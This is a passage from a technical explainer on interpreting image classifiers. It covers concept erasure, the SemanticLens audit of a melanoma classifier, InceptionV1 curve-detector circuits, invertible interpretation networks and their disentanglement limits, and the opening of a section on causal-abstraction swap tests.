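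"Harbour" alone could be sufficient for correctly classified ships, and "forest" alone for deer. This looks like reliance on the background, but a "harbour" vector derived from captions may also encode ships. The researchers had removed concepts too similar to the class names, yet "boat" was still in the vocabulary for ships. A language model rated most of the concepts in the explanations as relevant, but many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. One of the most common explanations for ships in CLIP consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Erasure can't show whether CLIP responds to something sausage-like in pictures of ships or the "sausage" vector encodes something else.

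### States that no image produces

Erasing a concept can also change the network's output for reasons unrelated to the concept. The later layers learned from activations produced by real images. A stop sign always has some colour, so activations with every colour removed may be unlike any the network has processed, and its output may be poor evidence of how it treats ordinary signs.

Erasing one concept can weaken a related one, and preventing this can require a larger change to the activations. Suppose two concept vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.81, as Net2Vec found for "dog" and "cat", and an activation vector of length 1 points exactly along "cat". Simple erasure of "dog" reduces the strength of "cat" from 1 to 1 − 0.81² = 0.34. Canizales and colleagues propose a method that keeps the strength of every other concept unchanged. Here it would keep "cat" at 1, but only by stretching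 the activation vector to a length of 1.7.

The study's own checks show how large such side effects can be. One existing erasure method first rebuilds the activations from a few concept vectors. In the VGG19 networks, this often changed the answer before any concept had been erased, so the researchers dropped the method for those networks. They also compared two ways of mapping edited activations back from CLIP. With one, erasing "wheels" raised the concept's measured strength from 0.93 to 10.6. With the one they chose, the strength fell only from 0.92 to 0.79. The concept was still largely detectable, so an unchanged answer after such an edit would be poor evidence that the network ignores wheels.

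Two controls would make an erasure test more convincing. Researchers could make an equally large change in a random direction and check that the network's output stays the same. They could also compare the edited activations with those produced by an image that lacks the concept, such as an artificial image of a grey stop sign. If the two sets of activations are far apart, the network's response to the edit is hard to interpret.

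### An audit of a skin-cancer classifier

TCAV and erasure both require someone to list the concepts to test. SemanticLens (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*) starts from the network's units and looks for those that match no expected concept. For each unit, it collects the image regions that activate the unit most, encodes them with a model such as CLIP, and averages the encodings. It then compares this average with the same model's encodings of text descriptions to sort units into valid, spurious and unexpected ones. A separate method estimates how much each unit contributes to a prediction.

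The researchers used SemanticLens to audit a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. Their standard was the ABCDE rule used by dermatologists: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. They turned it into visible concepts such as a ragged border and a blue-white veil. "Evolving" means change over time, which a single photograph can't show, so they used a crusty surface instead. They also listed features that should not matter, including rulers, plasters, hairs and reddish skin.

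The network had units for valid signs such as the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. It also had units for reddish skin and blue plasters, which contributed strongly to the "not melanoma" class, and for measuring scales, which contributed slightly more to "melanoma". These are shortcuts, since a plaster isn't evidence that a mole is harmless.

Dreyer and colleagues then tried two repairs. In one, they removed the 40 units, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer, that had labels for spurious concepts. In the other, they retrained the network on images with artificial rulers, plasters and similar features added at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images. But when they added a red tint to test images, the network with the 40 units removed still lost over 20 percentage points of accuracy on the non-melanoma images. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect.

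The audit therefore found a real problem, which the altered images confirmed independently of the unit labels, but it missed some of the units involved. The remaining units presumably still encoded enough redness to affect the answer, as expected if the encoding is distributed. If the researchers had stopped after removing the labelled units, they might have concluded that the network no longer depended on skin colour.

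### The right concept in the wrong rule

Even if an audit finds only the expected concepts and the output depends on each, the network can still combine them wrongly, as the retina classifier apparently did with aneurysms.

The tests in this section can miss such an error even under ideal conditions. For example, a network might calculate 2 × red + octagonal + STOP and answer "stop sign" if the total exceeds 3.5. On an ordinary stop sign, each concept has a strength of 1, so the total is 4. Raising any of the three raises the total, so each has a TCAV score of 1. Erasing any of them lowers the total to 3 or less, so each is a contrastive explanation by itself. A network that strictly required all three concepts would give the same erasure results.

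Suppose a freshly painted red octagon has no lettering and a "red" strength of 1.5. The total is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, so the network outputs "stop sign". Erasing "STOP" from a complete sign with equally bright paint would also have left a total of 4, which would have exposed the error. The result of an erasure test depends on which signs the auditors choose and how strongly each concept is present in them.

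## Curve detectors: reading a computation from the weights

The faulty stop-sign rule of 2 × red + octagonal + STOP is hard to catch by erasing concepts, but anyone who could read the weights would see that extra red can make up for missing lettering. They wouldn't need to find a freshly painted sign that exposes the problem. In deeper layers, though, the weights mean little without knowing what the earlier filters detect. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore first finds out what each unit detects, then interprets the weights between the units.

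Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI took both steps for ten filters in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. They use the word "circuit" for a group of units and the weights that connect them.

### Ten filters for curves

The ten filters, in an early layer called mixed3b, respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers a different orientation, so one might respond to arches and another to bowls. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments that these filters really detect curves.

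1. When a computer generates an image to activate a filter as strongly as possible, the image shows curves.
2. The photographs that activate a filter most contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Drawings of curves activate the filters, while straight lines and sharp corners have much less effect.
4. As a photograph of a curve rotates, one filter gradually becomes inactive and the next becomes active.
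5. The weights leading into a filter describe a sensible way to detect curves.
6. The later filters that use curve detectors respond to shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. A network with weights written by hand from this account behaves much like the original.

The first four arguments concern what activates the filters. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined these filters in detail, using one for the most laborious tests. This filter is active in only 11% of cases, and strong activations are far rarer. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and patches without a curve. He did not know how active the filter was on each patch. Patches that strongly activated the filter nearly always showed a curve.

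But most of the patches he would have classified as curves activated the filter weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors. There are so many inactive patches that mislabelling even a small fraction of them produces more false curves than there are real ones. For this reason they did not publish a precision-recall curve, so it remains uncertain how many curves in photographs the filter misses.

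The researchers instead measured how much of the filter's total activation came from curves. Suppose a filter has an activation of 300 on each of 10 patches with curves and 10 on each of 90 patches without. Curves make up only 10% of the active patches but contribute 3,000 of the total activation of 3,900, or 77%. For the real filter, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. To explain the rest, the researchers visualised which earlier filters had contributed to the activation, and many of the remaining patches seemed to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. These curves may be there, but the visualisation is built from earlier filters for lines and curves, so it would tend to show curves in any patch that activates those filters.

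Drawings are better evidence than photographs, because the researchers controlled what was in them. Many of the photographs that most activated the filter showed clocks, so those photographs alone couldn't rule out a clock detector. Simple drawn curves raised the filter's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. Colour made little difference. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

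Rotation tests showed that the ten filters cover orientations unevenly, with two large gaps. Other filters that respond to two orientations at once help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps.

### How the weights build a curve

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over five layers. The first contains filters that detect edges where a particular side is dark and the other light. The second combines these into edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and respond whichever side is dark. The third combines those into detectors for short lines and tiny curves, and the fourth has detectors for longer lines and early curve detectors. The fifth, mixed3b, combines the lines and early curves into the full curve detectors.

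The last step is the easiest to read. Each early curve detector connects to a full one through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each position in the patch. If the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. If they prefer opposing orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. Smaller pieces that run in the right direction at any point along the curve therefore raise the full detector's activation, and pieces that bend the wrong way lower it.

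A simplified arch detector, with invented weights, needs only three positions.

| Earlier filter | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Small arch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small bowl | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose each earlier filter has an activation of 1 where its pattern occurs and 0 elsewhere, and the constant is −2. An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so its lines add 3. It also activates the small-arch filter in all three positions, which adds another 3, so the result is 6 − 2 = 4. Without its right-hand third, the arch gives 4 − 2 = 2. A level straight line gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the network replaces with zero. A bowl falls on the left, is level in the middle and rises on the right, so its lines add −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. Its small bowls add −3, so the result is −4 − 2 =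 −6, which also becomes zero.

The real filter gave the same order on photographs. Before the network removed negative values, the filter's output was highest for good curves, lower for imperfect ones, near zero for straight lines, and most negative for opposing curves. The inhibition may also explain why early curve detectors in the fourth layer respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while the full detectors in the fifth layer do not respond to them at all.

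A pattern of weights that detects an arch can detect a bowl when turned upside down. The ten curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, and so are many of the filters that feed them. Someone who understands one copy largely understands the others, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

This reading is approximate, however. In InceptionV1, each of these 5 by 5 grids combines two smaller steps, and Olah and colleagues ignore the zeroing of negative values between them. They also do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

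The same approach works for some concepts that nobody would have thought to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes filters that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. This pattern often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. A method that starts from a list of named concepts would probably have missed these filters.

### Writing the weights by hand

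If researchers understand how a circuit works, they should be able to build one. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) started with a blank network and set its weights according to their account of the curve circuit, without training it or copying weights from InceptionV1. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, leading up to the curve detectors. The artificial network has about 50,000 weights.

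The researchers then showed both networks the same drawn curves, which varied in radius and orientation. The artificial filters' activations were close to those of the trained ones. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes this as a sign that the researchers had correctly identified how this part of InceptionV1 is organised.

The trained weights show the same pattern as the hand-written ones, which supports the claim that InceptionV1 calculates curves this way. Similar activations alone would not justify that claim, since two networks can produce them through different calculations. The artificial network shows that this method is enough to produce roughly the right behaviour. But its filters are less robust to changes of colour and texture than the originals, so the account must leave out something that the trained weights do.

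The comparison also covers only the activations of the curve filters, so it cannot show whether InceptionV1 would still classify photographs correctly with the artificial filters in place of its own. Later layers might depend on details that the artificial filters lack, such as a response to coloured edges. Testing this requires removing the trained filters, recording the loss in accuracy, inserting the artificial ones, and measuring how much of the lost accuracy they restore.

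The third claim about the stop-sign classifier was that it gets its answer from "red" and "octagonal" by the intended rule. Nobody intended a rule for curves, so the equivalent claim is that a filter's activation follows from lines and smaller curves by the rule the researchers wrote down. Probes and erasure can show that lines are present and that they matter, but only the weights show how the network combines lines and smaller curves. The main part of the rule seems to be known for these ten filters.

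### From a curve to a decision

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They argue that the basics of a family of filters are usually clear at a glance, and that they spent most of the time on detail that other families may not need. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of the units in the early layers. He added that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

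Some of this effort might carry over from one network to another. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, but they call their evidence for such similarities anecdotal. Even when two networks contain the same kind of filter, the weights that produce it may differ.

Curves are unusually easy to study because a program can draw them at every radius and orientation, and their detectors are only a few layers from the pixels. Drawing every kind of dog is much harder. The right label for a filter can be unclear just one layer later. One filter there seems to detect upward-facing curves, with odd responses at two other orientations, but it actually detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. An auditor who labeled it a curve detector would misinterpret all its outgoing weights.

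Another problem is that some filters respond to several unrelated things. One in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected filters each respond to five unrelated things, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and we cannot tell from its value which of them the network uses. The researchers could trace how this mixing arises in one case. A filter detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and the next layer spreads "car" over several filters that mainly detect dogs. Because of this spreading, called superposition, a circuit that is readable in one layer can be hard to read in the next.

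A curve detector also doesn't determine the network's classification by itself. Many layers separate mixed3b from the category scores, and fully explaining "stop sign" would require tracing the shape, colour and lettering through all of them. Some later circuits are partly understood. InceptionV1 has separate paths for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before later filters combine them. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, as expected from the circuit. These findings are still far from giving a rule for a whole category. Olah and colleagues accept that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a network's behaviour, but hope that enough of these narrow claims will eventually explain that behaviour.

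Reading weights has one advantage for the fourth claim, about untested inputs, because the weights are the same for every image. If a circuit is small enough, people could work out mathematically what it does in cases they have never tried. The neglected small weights make this harder. Suppose the arch detector in the example had another 200 unexplained weights of 0.02 each. If an image with no lines or curves activated all of those inputs at a strength of 1, the detector would give 4 − 2 = 2, the same result as for two-thirds of an arch.

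### Automating the search

Later researchers have tried to find circuits with less manual work. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method that removes connections from a network while keeping a chosen feature, and measures how well the feature is preserved as more connections are removed. The method can trace a circuit back through several layers towards the pixels, which would be laborious by hand.

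Researchers have since used pruning to extract a circuit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In one version, the circuits needed only 6% of the original network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. Pruning is useful for locating the connections that matter most, but a circuit that correctly classifies images the full network gets wrong is not a faithful copy of how the full network decides. The removed 94% must have affected its decisions, even if it made them worse.

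Sparse autoencoders address the problem of filters with several meanings by learning features that a circuit can connect instead of filters. Researchers have built such circuits for vision transformers and used them to find shortcuts and reduce their effect, though the project still involved annotating about 6,600 features by hand.

These methods mainly automate the search for the relevant parts and connections. A pruned circuit for "stop sign" might keep filters for red, straight edges and lettering, but a person would still have to work out from the weights whether the network requires all three or whether one can make up for the absence of another.

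## Invertible interpretation networks: translating a whole layer into named factors

In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) translate all of a layer's activations at once, whereas tracing a circuit explains one part of a network at a time. Because Net2Vec had found that networks spread concepts over many filters, Esser et al. train a second network to re-express the activations as blocks of numbers, one for each named concept. The second network is invertible, so researchers can change one block and translate the result back into activations.

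### Splitting the network

The method leaves the original network, f, unchanged and divides it at the chosen layer. E stands for everything up to that layer and G for everything after it, so f(x) = G(E(x)). For an image x, the layer's activations are a list of N numbers, z = E(x). The translation T turns them into another list of N numbers, which the researchers divide into blocks called factors:

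T(z) = (z̃₀, z̃₁, …, z̃ₖ)

The factors z̃₁ to z̃ₖ have names, such as "digit" or "colour". The residual factor, z̃₀, holds everything else that the layer encodes. This factor is necessary because T is invertible, so it must keep all the information, and nobody can list every concept.

To test a traffic-sign classifier, for example, researchers could translate the activations for a stop sign, replace the "colour" factor with that of a blue sign, apply the inverse T⁻¹, and run G on the result. If they leave the factors unchanged, T⁻¹ returns the original activations and the output stays the same. A sparse autoencoder cannot guarantee this, because it reconstructs the activations only approximately.

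### How a coupling layer inverts

T is a stack of blocks, each with three invertible layers. One rescales and shifts every number, and another shuffles the numbers into a fixed random order. The third, an affine coupling layer, splits its input into two halves, h₁ and h₂, and calculates

h̃₁ = h₁ · s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂)

h̃₂ = h₂ · s₂(h̃₁) + t₂(h̃₁)

The functions s and t are small neural networks. Nobody has to invert them, because the way back uses them with the same inputs:

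h₂ = (h̃₂ − t₂(h̃₁)) / s₂(h̃₁)

h₁ = (h̃₁ − t₁(h₂)) / s₁(h₂)

Suppose each half is a single number, and both steps use s(h) = h² + 1 and t(h) = −h. For the input (1, 2), the first step gives 1 × 5 − 2 = 3, and the second gives 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Starting from (3, 17), the inverse recovers the original numbers by computing (17 + 3)/10 = 2 and then (3 + 2)/5 = 1. The function s has no inverse, since s(2) = s(−2), but the layer is still invertible as long as s is never zero.

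Training also requires the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which T stretches a small volume around a point. For an arbitrary function of N numbers, calculating it takes roughly N³ operations, or 8.6 billion for a layer with 2,048 activations. A coupling layer requires far fewer. The first step multiplies h₁ by 5 and leaves h₂ unchanged, so it stretches the volume by 5 (its other effects only shift or slant the volume). The second step stretches it by 10, so the determinant is 5 × 10 = 50. In a larger layer, the determinant is the product of all the scales.

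### Learning factors from pairs of images

T learns a concept from pairs of images that share it, such as two photographs of the same kind of animal. Training treats every number in T's output as following a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, independently of the others. For two images a and b that share concept F, the values of factor F should also be correlated with a strength of σ, which Esser and colleagues set to 0.9. The loss for one pair is the sum of three lines:

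½‖T(zᵃ)‖² − log |det T′(zᵃ)|

½‖T(zᵇ) without factor F‖² − log |det T′(zᵇ)|

½‖T(zᵇ) in factor F − σ · T(zᵃ) in factor F‖² / (1 − σ²)

The published formula lacks the three factors of 1/2 that the normal distribution requires. On their own, the squared lengths in the first two lines would make T shrink all the numbers to zero. The determinants prevent this, because shrinking lowers them and so raises the loss.

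The third line pushes the two images toward similar values in factor F. If the first image has a value of 1 there, the second adds nothing to the loss with a value of 0.9, about 2.1 with a value of 0, and 9.5 with a value of −1. In any other factor, a value of −1 adds only 0.5. T therefore lowers the loss by putting what the images share into factor F and their differences into the other factors.

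Labelled pairs can be hard to find, so Esser and colleagues also create them from two sketches. For "roundness", one sketch has mostly round curves and the other mostly angular ones. A style-transfer program, which redraws a picture in the style of another, applies each sketch to every training image. These pairs differ in the concept instead of sharing it, so the loss is set up to encourage correlation in every factor except F. This saves a lot of labelling, but the factor will capture whatever the program changes, which could include texture or line thickness.

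### How large should a factor be?

The researchers choose how many of the N numbers each factor gets by scoring the factors. For each concept, they measure how strongly each activation correlates between paired images that share the concept, and add up these correlations to get the factor's score. The residual gets the highest possible score, N. Each factor's size is proportional to the exponential of its score.

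They tried this on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in random colours. One network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, and the other was a classifier that only had to identify the digit. The layer they studied in each network had 64 activations.

| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

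The factor sizes are a poor measure of what a layer encodes, although Esser and colleagues point out that the colour factor is smaller in the classifier, which does not need colour. The published sizes fit scores that average the correlations rather than sum them. (With sums, the autoencoder's 12 numbers for "digit" would need an average correlation of 0.98, which is implausible for different drawings in different colours.) With averages, the residual has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72 and a concept with no correlation has a weight of e⁰ = 1, so two concepts that the layer did not encode at all would still get 13 of the 64 numbers each. The autoencoder's 12 numbers for "digit" are about what zero correlation would give, although it has to encode the digit to reproduce the image.

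### What happened when the factors changed

In the first experiments, the original network was an autoencoder, so its second half could turn edited activations into pictures. The researchers combined the "animal class" factor of one photograph with the residual of another, which produced the first photograph's kind of animal looking in the same direction as the animal in the second. In fashion photographs, they transferred clothing from one person to another while keeping the pose. On ColorMNIST, they swapped digit, colour and residual separately. These are selected examples with no quantitative score, but they show that the named factors had a large effect on the intended concept.

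To test classifiers, the researchers moved one factor in small random steps that stayed near its usual range, kept the others fixed, and ran the second half of the network after each step. The ColorMNIST classifier, which was about 97% accurate, often changed its answer as the digit factor moved but hardly responded to the colour factor. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise animals barely responded to a greyness factor but often changed its answer as the roundness factor moved, so it seems to rely partly on contour shape.

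This is evidence for the second of the four claims about the stop-sign classifier, that the output depends on the concept. Changing a factor also has an advantage over erasing a concept vector, which can produce activations unlike those of any image. T learns to map the usual activations to a bell curve, so moderate values of a factor should translate back into fairly ordinary activations. Esser and colleagues illustrate this by moving in a straight line between two images. Doing this with the autoencoder's activations gave pictures with ghostly double outlines, while doing it with T's factors gave clean ones.

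However, a weak response could mean either that the network discarded colour before this layer or that it keeps colour here and ignores it afterwards. In the first case, colour might change the layer's activations by only 0.01. T would stretch this difference by a factor of about 100 to give it a normal size, so a full step in the colour factor would move the activations by only 0.01. The output is insensitive to colour in both cases, but an auditor who wants to know how the network works would need to distinguish them.

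T can also be used to generate new images by drawing random factors, translating them back, and running the autoencoder's second half on the result. This version needs no pairs. The table compares it with the best of five earlier generators on each dataset, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

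| Dataset | T with an autoencoder | Best earlier generator |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 45.7 | 55.2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 20.2 | 30.3 |

Good scores mean that T matched the overall distribution of the activations well. They are not evidence that any part of T's output corresponds to a concept.

### Why the unsupervised version cannot find the concepts

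Invertibility guarantees that T loses no information, but it does not ensure that the "colour" factor means colour. That depends entirely on the training, since shuffling the activations at random would also lose no information.

Without pairs, the loss for an image is ½‖T(z)‖² − log |det T′(z)|. Esser and colleagues suggest that users can give the resulting coordinates a meaning after training. But rotating the coordinates leaves this loss unchanged. Suppose T has found the ideal solution, with colour in the first coordinate and digit shape in the second, and we replace T(z) with R · T(z), where R is a rotation. The first term stays the same because a rotation preserves a vector's length. The second stays the same because det(R · T′) = det R · det T′, and det R = 1.

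For example, rotating the values (1, 2) by 45 degrees gives about (2.12, 0.71), and the squared length stays 5. But each new coordinate mixes colour with shape, and the loss provides no reason to prefer the original coordinates.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is also true of other distributions. For any distribution with independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible functions mix all the coordinates and leave the distribution unchanged. A representation is disentangled if each of its parts varies with only one underlying property of the data. Unlabelled data therefore can't distinguish the disentangled representation from the mixed ones. Without labels, a method can find the disentangled one only if it happens to favour the right solution for the data in question.

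They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. An auditor who trained T without pairs would likewise have no reliable way to tell whether T had separated the factors well.

### What pairs can guarantee

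Training on pairs rules out the rotation in the example. Suppose the images in each pair share a digit, so the digit coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 and the colour coordinate a correlation of 0. After the rotation, both have a correlation of 0.45. The average loss for the second image, leaving out the determinant, rises from 1 to about 3.1, so training favours the unmixed version. Rotations within a factor still don't change the loss, though. If "colour" has 19 coordinates, only the whole block has a meaning, so labelling its seventh coordinate "red" would be unjustified.

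Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, identify another limitation of training on pairs. They divide disentanglement into two properties. A factor is consistent if its concept stays the same whenever the factor does, and restricted if changing the factor changes only that concept. They prove that, under ideal training, pairs that share a concept guarantee consistency but not restriction.

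To see why, suppose the digits come in every hue with equal probability, and a translation turns the hue by 90 degrees whenever the digit factor changes from 3 to 8. Two images that share a digit undergo the same turn, and their hues were already random, so the pairs have exactly the same statistics as before. Training on pairs with the same digit therefore can't detect that changing the digit factor also changes the colour.

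Adding pairs that share a colour would fix this, because the colour factor would then have to determine the hue by itself. Changing one named factor should not change the other named concepts if each has its own pairs, but it may still change something in the residual, which has none. Suppose an auditor trains T with pairs for "red" and "octagonal" but not for the word STOP. Changing the "octagonal" factor might also alter the lettering, and the auditor would then attribute the lettering's effect to the octagonal shape. Pairs made from two sketches have the opposite weakness. They guarantee that the factor changes only its own concept, but another factor may change that concept too.

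These guarantees come from a theory that assumes perfectly trained generative models, so they apply to T only as a guide. Results in practice may be better than the theory guarantees. Among 864 models that Shu and colleagues trained with pairs or labels for a single concept, consistency and restriction usually occurred together, though they could not explain why.

### Beards and gender

Correlated concepts are harder to separate. Esser and colleagues trained T without pairs on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, then found a direction for "beard" by subtracting the average for faces without beards from the average for faces with them. When they moved four faces along this direction, three also changed gender. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in CelebA, which contains hardly any women with beards.

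The loss requires independent factors, which makes this unavoidable. Suppose that gender and beard are two numbers with a correlation of 0.8. Two factors that matched them exactly would have the same correlation, so they could not be independent. An independent pair would be

u₁ = gender

u₂ = (beard − 0.8 × gender) / 0.6

Solving for the beard gives 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂, so raising u₁ by 1 changes gender by 1 and the beard by 0.8. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves more generally that when the true properties are correlated, a disentangled representation with independent factors can never fit the data as well as a mixed one. According to *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021), correlated properties cannot be encoded in independent parts of a representation even with full supervision. The paper proposes requiring only conditional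 independence, and reports that the resulting representations still work when the correlation changes.

Concept vectors have a similar problem. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that adding the vector for "necktie" to a face could also add a moustache. They trained all the vectors together, with a penalty for any pair that was not perpendicular. The vectors ended up almost perfectly perpendicular and could still detect their concepts nearly as well. But perpendicular vectors are not necessarily correct, and Erogullari and colleagues note that too strong a penalty would probably produce random perpendicular directions.

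For a stop-sign classifier, the remedy is to train T on images in which the concepts vary separately, such as the artificial signs of Dankworth and colleagues. Auditors could then combine the colour factor of one sign with the shape factor of another and record the classifier's output for each combination. This would test the third claim by distinguishing a network that requires both "red" and "octagonal" from one that needs only "red". If T were trained only on ordinary road photographs, it would have almost no examples of a blue octagon, and the activations it produced for one would be unreliable.

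### Recovering what a layer has discarded

T can translate only the information that reaches the layer. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (*Making Sense of CNNs*, 2020) extended the method to the information the network discards, which they call its invariances. They first trained an autoencoder that keeps nearly everything in the image. A second invertible network then separated the autoencoder's code into the part that the layer's activations determine and the remainder, v.

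Training makes v follow a standard normal distribution that does not depend on the activations. Researchers can therefore keep the activations of one image fixed, draw many random values of v, and turn each combination into a picture. The layer has discarded the properties that vary between the pictures. A translation like T can also convert each combination into named factors.

In one experiment, the researchers applied this method at 20 stages of training SqueezeNet, a small classifier, on ColorMNIST. They measured how much of each factor's variation came from the layer's activations.

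| Training steps | Digit | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

The untrained network's activations mostly reflected the background colour, which fills most of the image. During training, they came to reflect mainly the digit instead. SqueezeNet could have kept the colour information and ignored it in its last step, but the network removed most of that information earlier. These percentages are better evidence of what a layer encodes than the sizes of T's factors.

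Rombach and colleagues also examined FaceNet, a network for recognising people. Its deeper layers increasingly discarded the pose of the head, as they should, but glasses remained visible in the pictures at every layer. When the researchers changed the glasses factor and ran FaceNet on the edited face, its output changed a lot. FaceNet might therefore fail to recognise someone who has just put on glasses. This second test makes the finding more convincing because it directly measures FaceNet's response to a new image.

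The pictures alone could mislead. Suppose a layer encodes only the word STOP, and the method learns from ordinary road photographs. Every picture it generates from a stop sign's activations will show a red octagon, because the word appears on red octagons in those photographs. Someone who assumes that the layer encodes whatever stays constant across the pictures would wrongly conclude that it encodes colour and shape.

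The researchers also used the method to confirm an earlier finding that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet relies on texture. The method turned the network's activations for patches of texture into pictures of whole objects of the matching class, but its pictures for images with altered textures were unrecognisable. A version trained on images with altered textures recognised shapes instead.

### Turning activations into images with diffusion models

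Newer methods replace the invertible network with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) guided such a model with the activation maps from a classifier's last layer before the averaging over positions. They generated 10,000 images from the activations of ImageNet photographs and ran each one through the classifier. The table gives the typical cosine similarity between the new activations and the original ones, and how often the classifier chose the same class.

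| Network | Similarity | Same class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 7.14 |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 11.56 |

The images are realistic and often close to the originals. But the classifier's answer depends only on these activations, so images from an exact inverse would always get the same class as the originals. With the diffusion model, 63–81% of the images keep their class, and they produce noticeably different activations. When the researchers first averaged the activations over all positions, only 18–23% kept their class.

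Neukirch and colleagues suggest using the method to show the effect of strengthening or weakening a concept in the activations. This is useful for spotting unexpected changes, but some of the changes in the picture may come from the diffusion model. Running the second half of the classifier on the edited activations avoids this problem. A failed reconstruction also doesn't prove that the activations lack information. In *Readout Representation* (2025), another method often produced images of a single colour from CLIP's activations, even though they contain enough information to match photographs with captions.

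### Invertible maps in 2026

Translating activations into concepts, changing the concepts and translating back has become a general scheme. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) writes it as h⁻¹ ∘ f ∘ h, where h extracts the concepts and f changes them, and includes sparse autoencoders among the ways to find h. Other researchers fit invertible maps to match activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm, so it is even more important to ask how much of the match comes from the map rather than the network.

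Nützel, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters*, show that an invertible map can be nearly useless in practice. They placed one between the two halves of an autoencoder for medical images and trained it to arrange the images by their content. Without further limits, the map stretched some directions more than 360-fold and squeezed nearly all the variation into a tiny share of the dimensions. The original numbers were still recoverable in principle, but inverting the map could make small errors very large.

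They therefore limited the map so that the distance between any two points stays between 0.61 and 1.65 times its original value. The FID of generated CT scans improved from 20.23 without a map to 15.46 with the limited map. Esser and colleagues' loss makes total collapse less likely because it gives every coordinate a normal spread. But it does not limit how much more T stretches one direction than another, so an auditor should check how much each factor changes the activations.

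*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a separate invertible network for each concept and gives it the concept's labels directly. To test a concept such as "red", the method replaces it with one that excludes it, such as "blue", and generates new values for the concept's representation that fit the new label and the input. This avoids one of the problems with erasing "red", because the sign still has a colour. However, the generated values can only be as good as the training examples.

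## Alignment maps: how a test of reasoning can be passed by accident

The invertible network of Esser and colleagues starts from concepts and leaves auditors to work out which rule connects them to the output. In another approach, researchers start by writing the rule as an algorithm, then search for a translation of the layer under which the network responds to changes as the algorithm does. A match would support the third claim about the stop-sign classifier, that its answer follows from "red" and "octagonal" by the intended rule. But a flexible enough translation can produce a match even with a rule the network does not use.

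### The swap test

The approach comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model accurately summarises a more detailed one. Here the algorithm is the simple model and the network is the detailed one. For the stop-sign rule, the algorithm has two intermediate variables, "red" and "octagonal", and outputs "stop sign" if both are true.

To compare the two, researchers choose a pair of inputs, called the base and the source. They run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source. To make the same change in the network, they run it on the base, replace the activations in the part of the layer that supposedly holds the variable with those the source produces, and then run the later layers. The network passes this swap test (technically, an interchange intervention) if its output matches the algorithm's.

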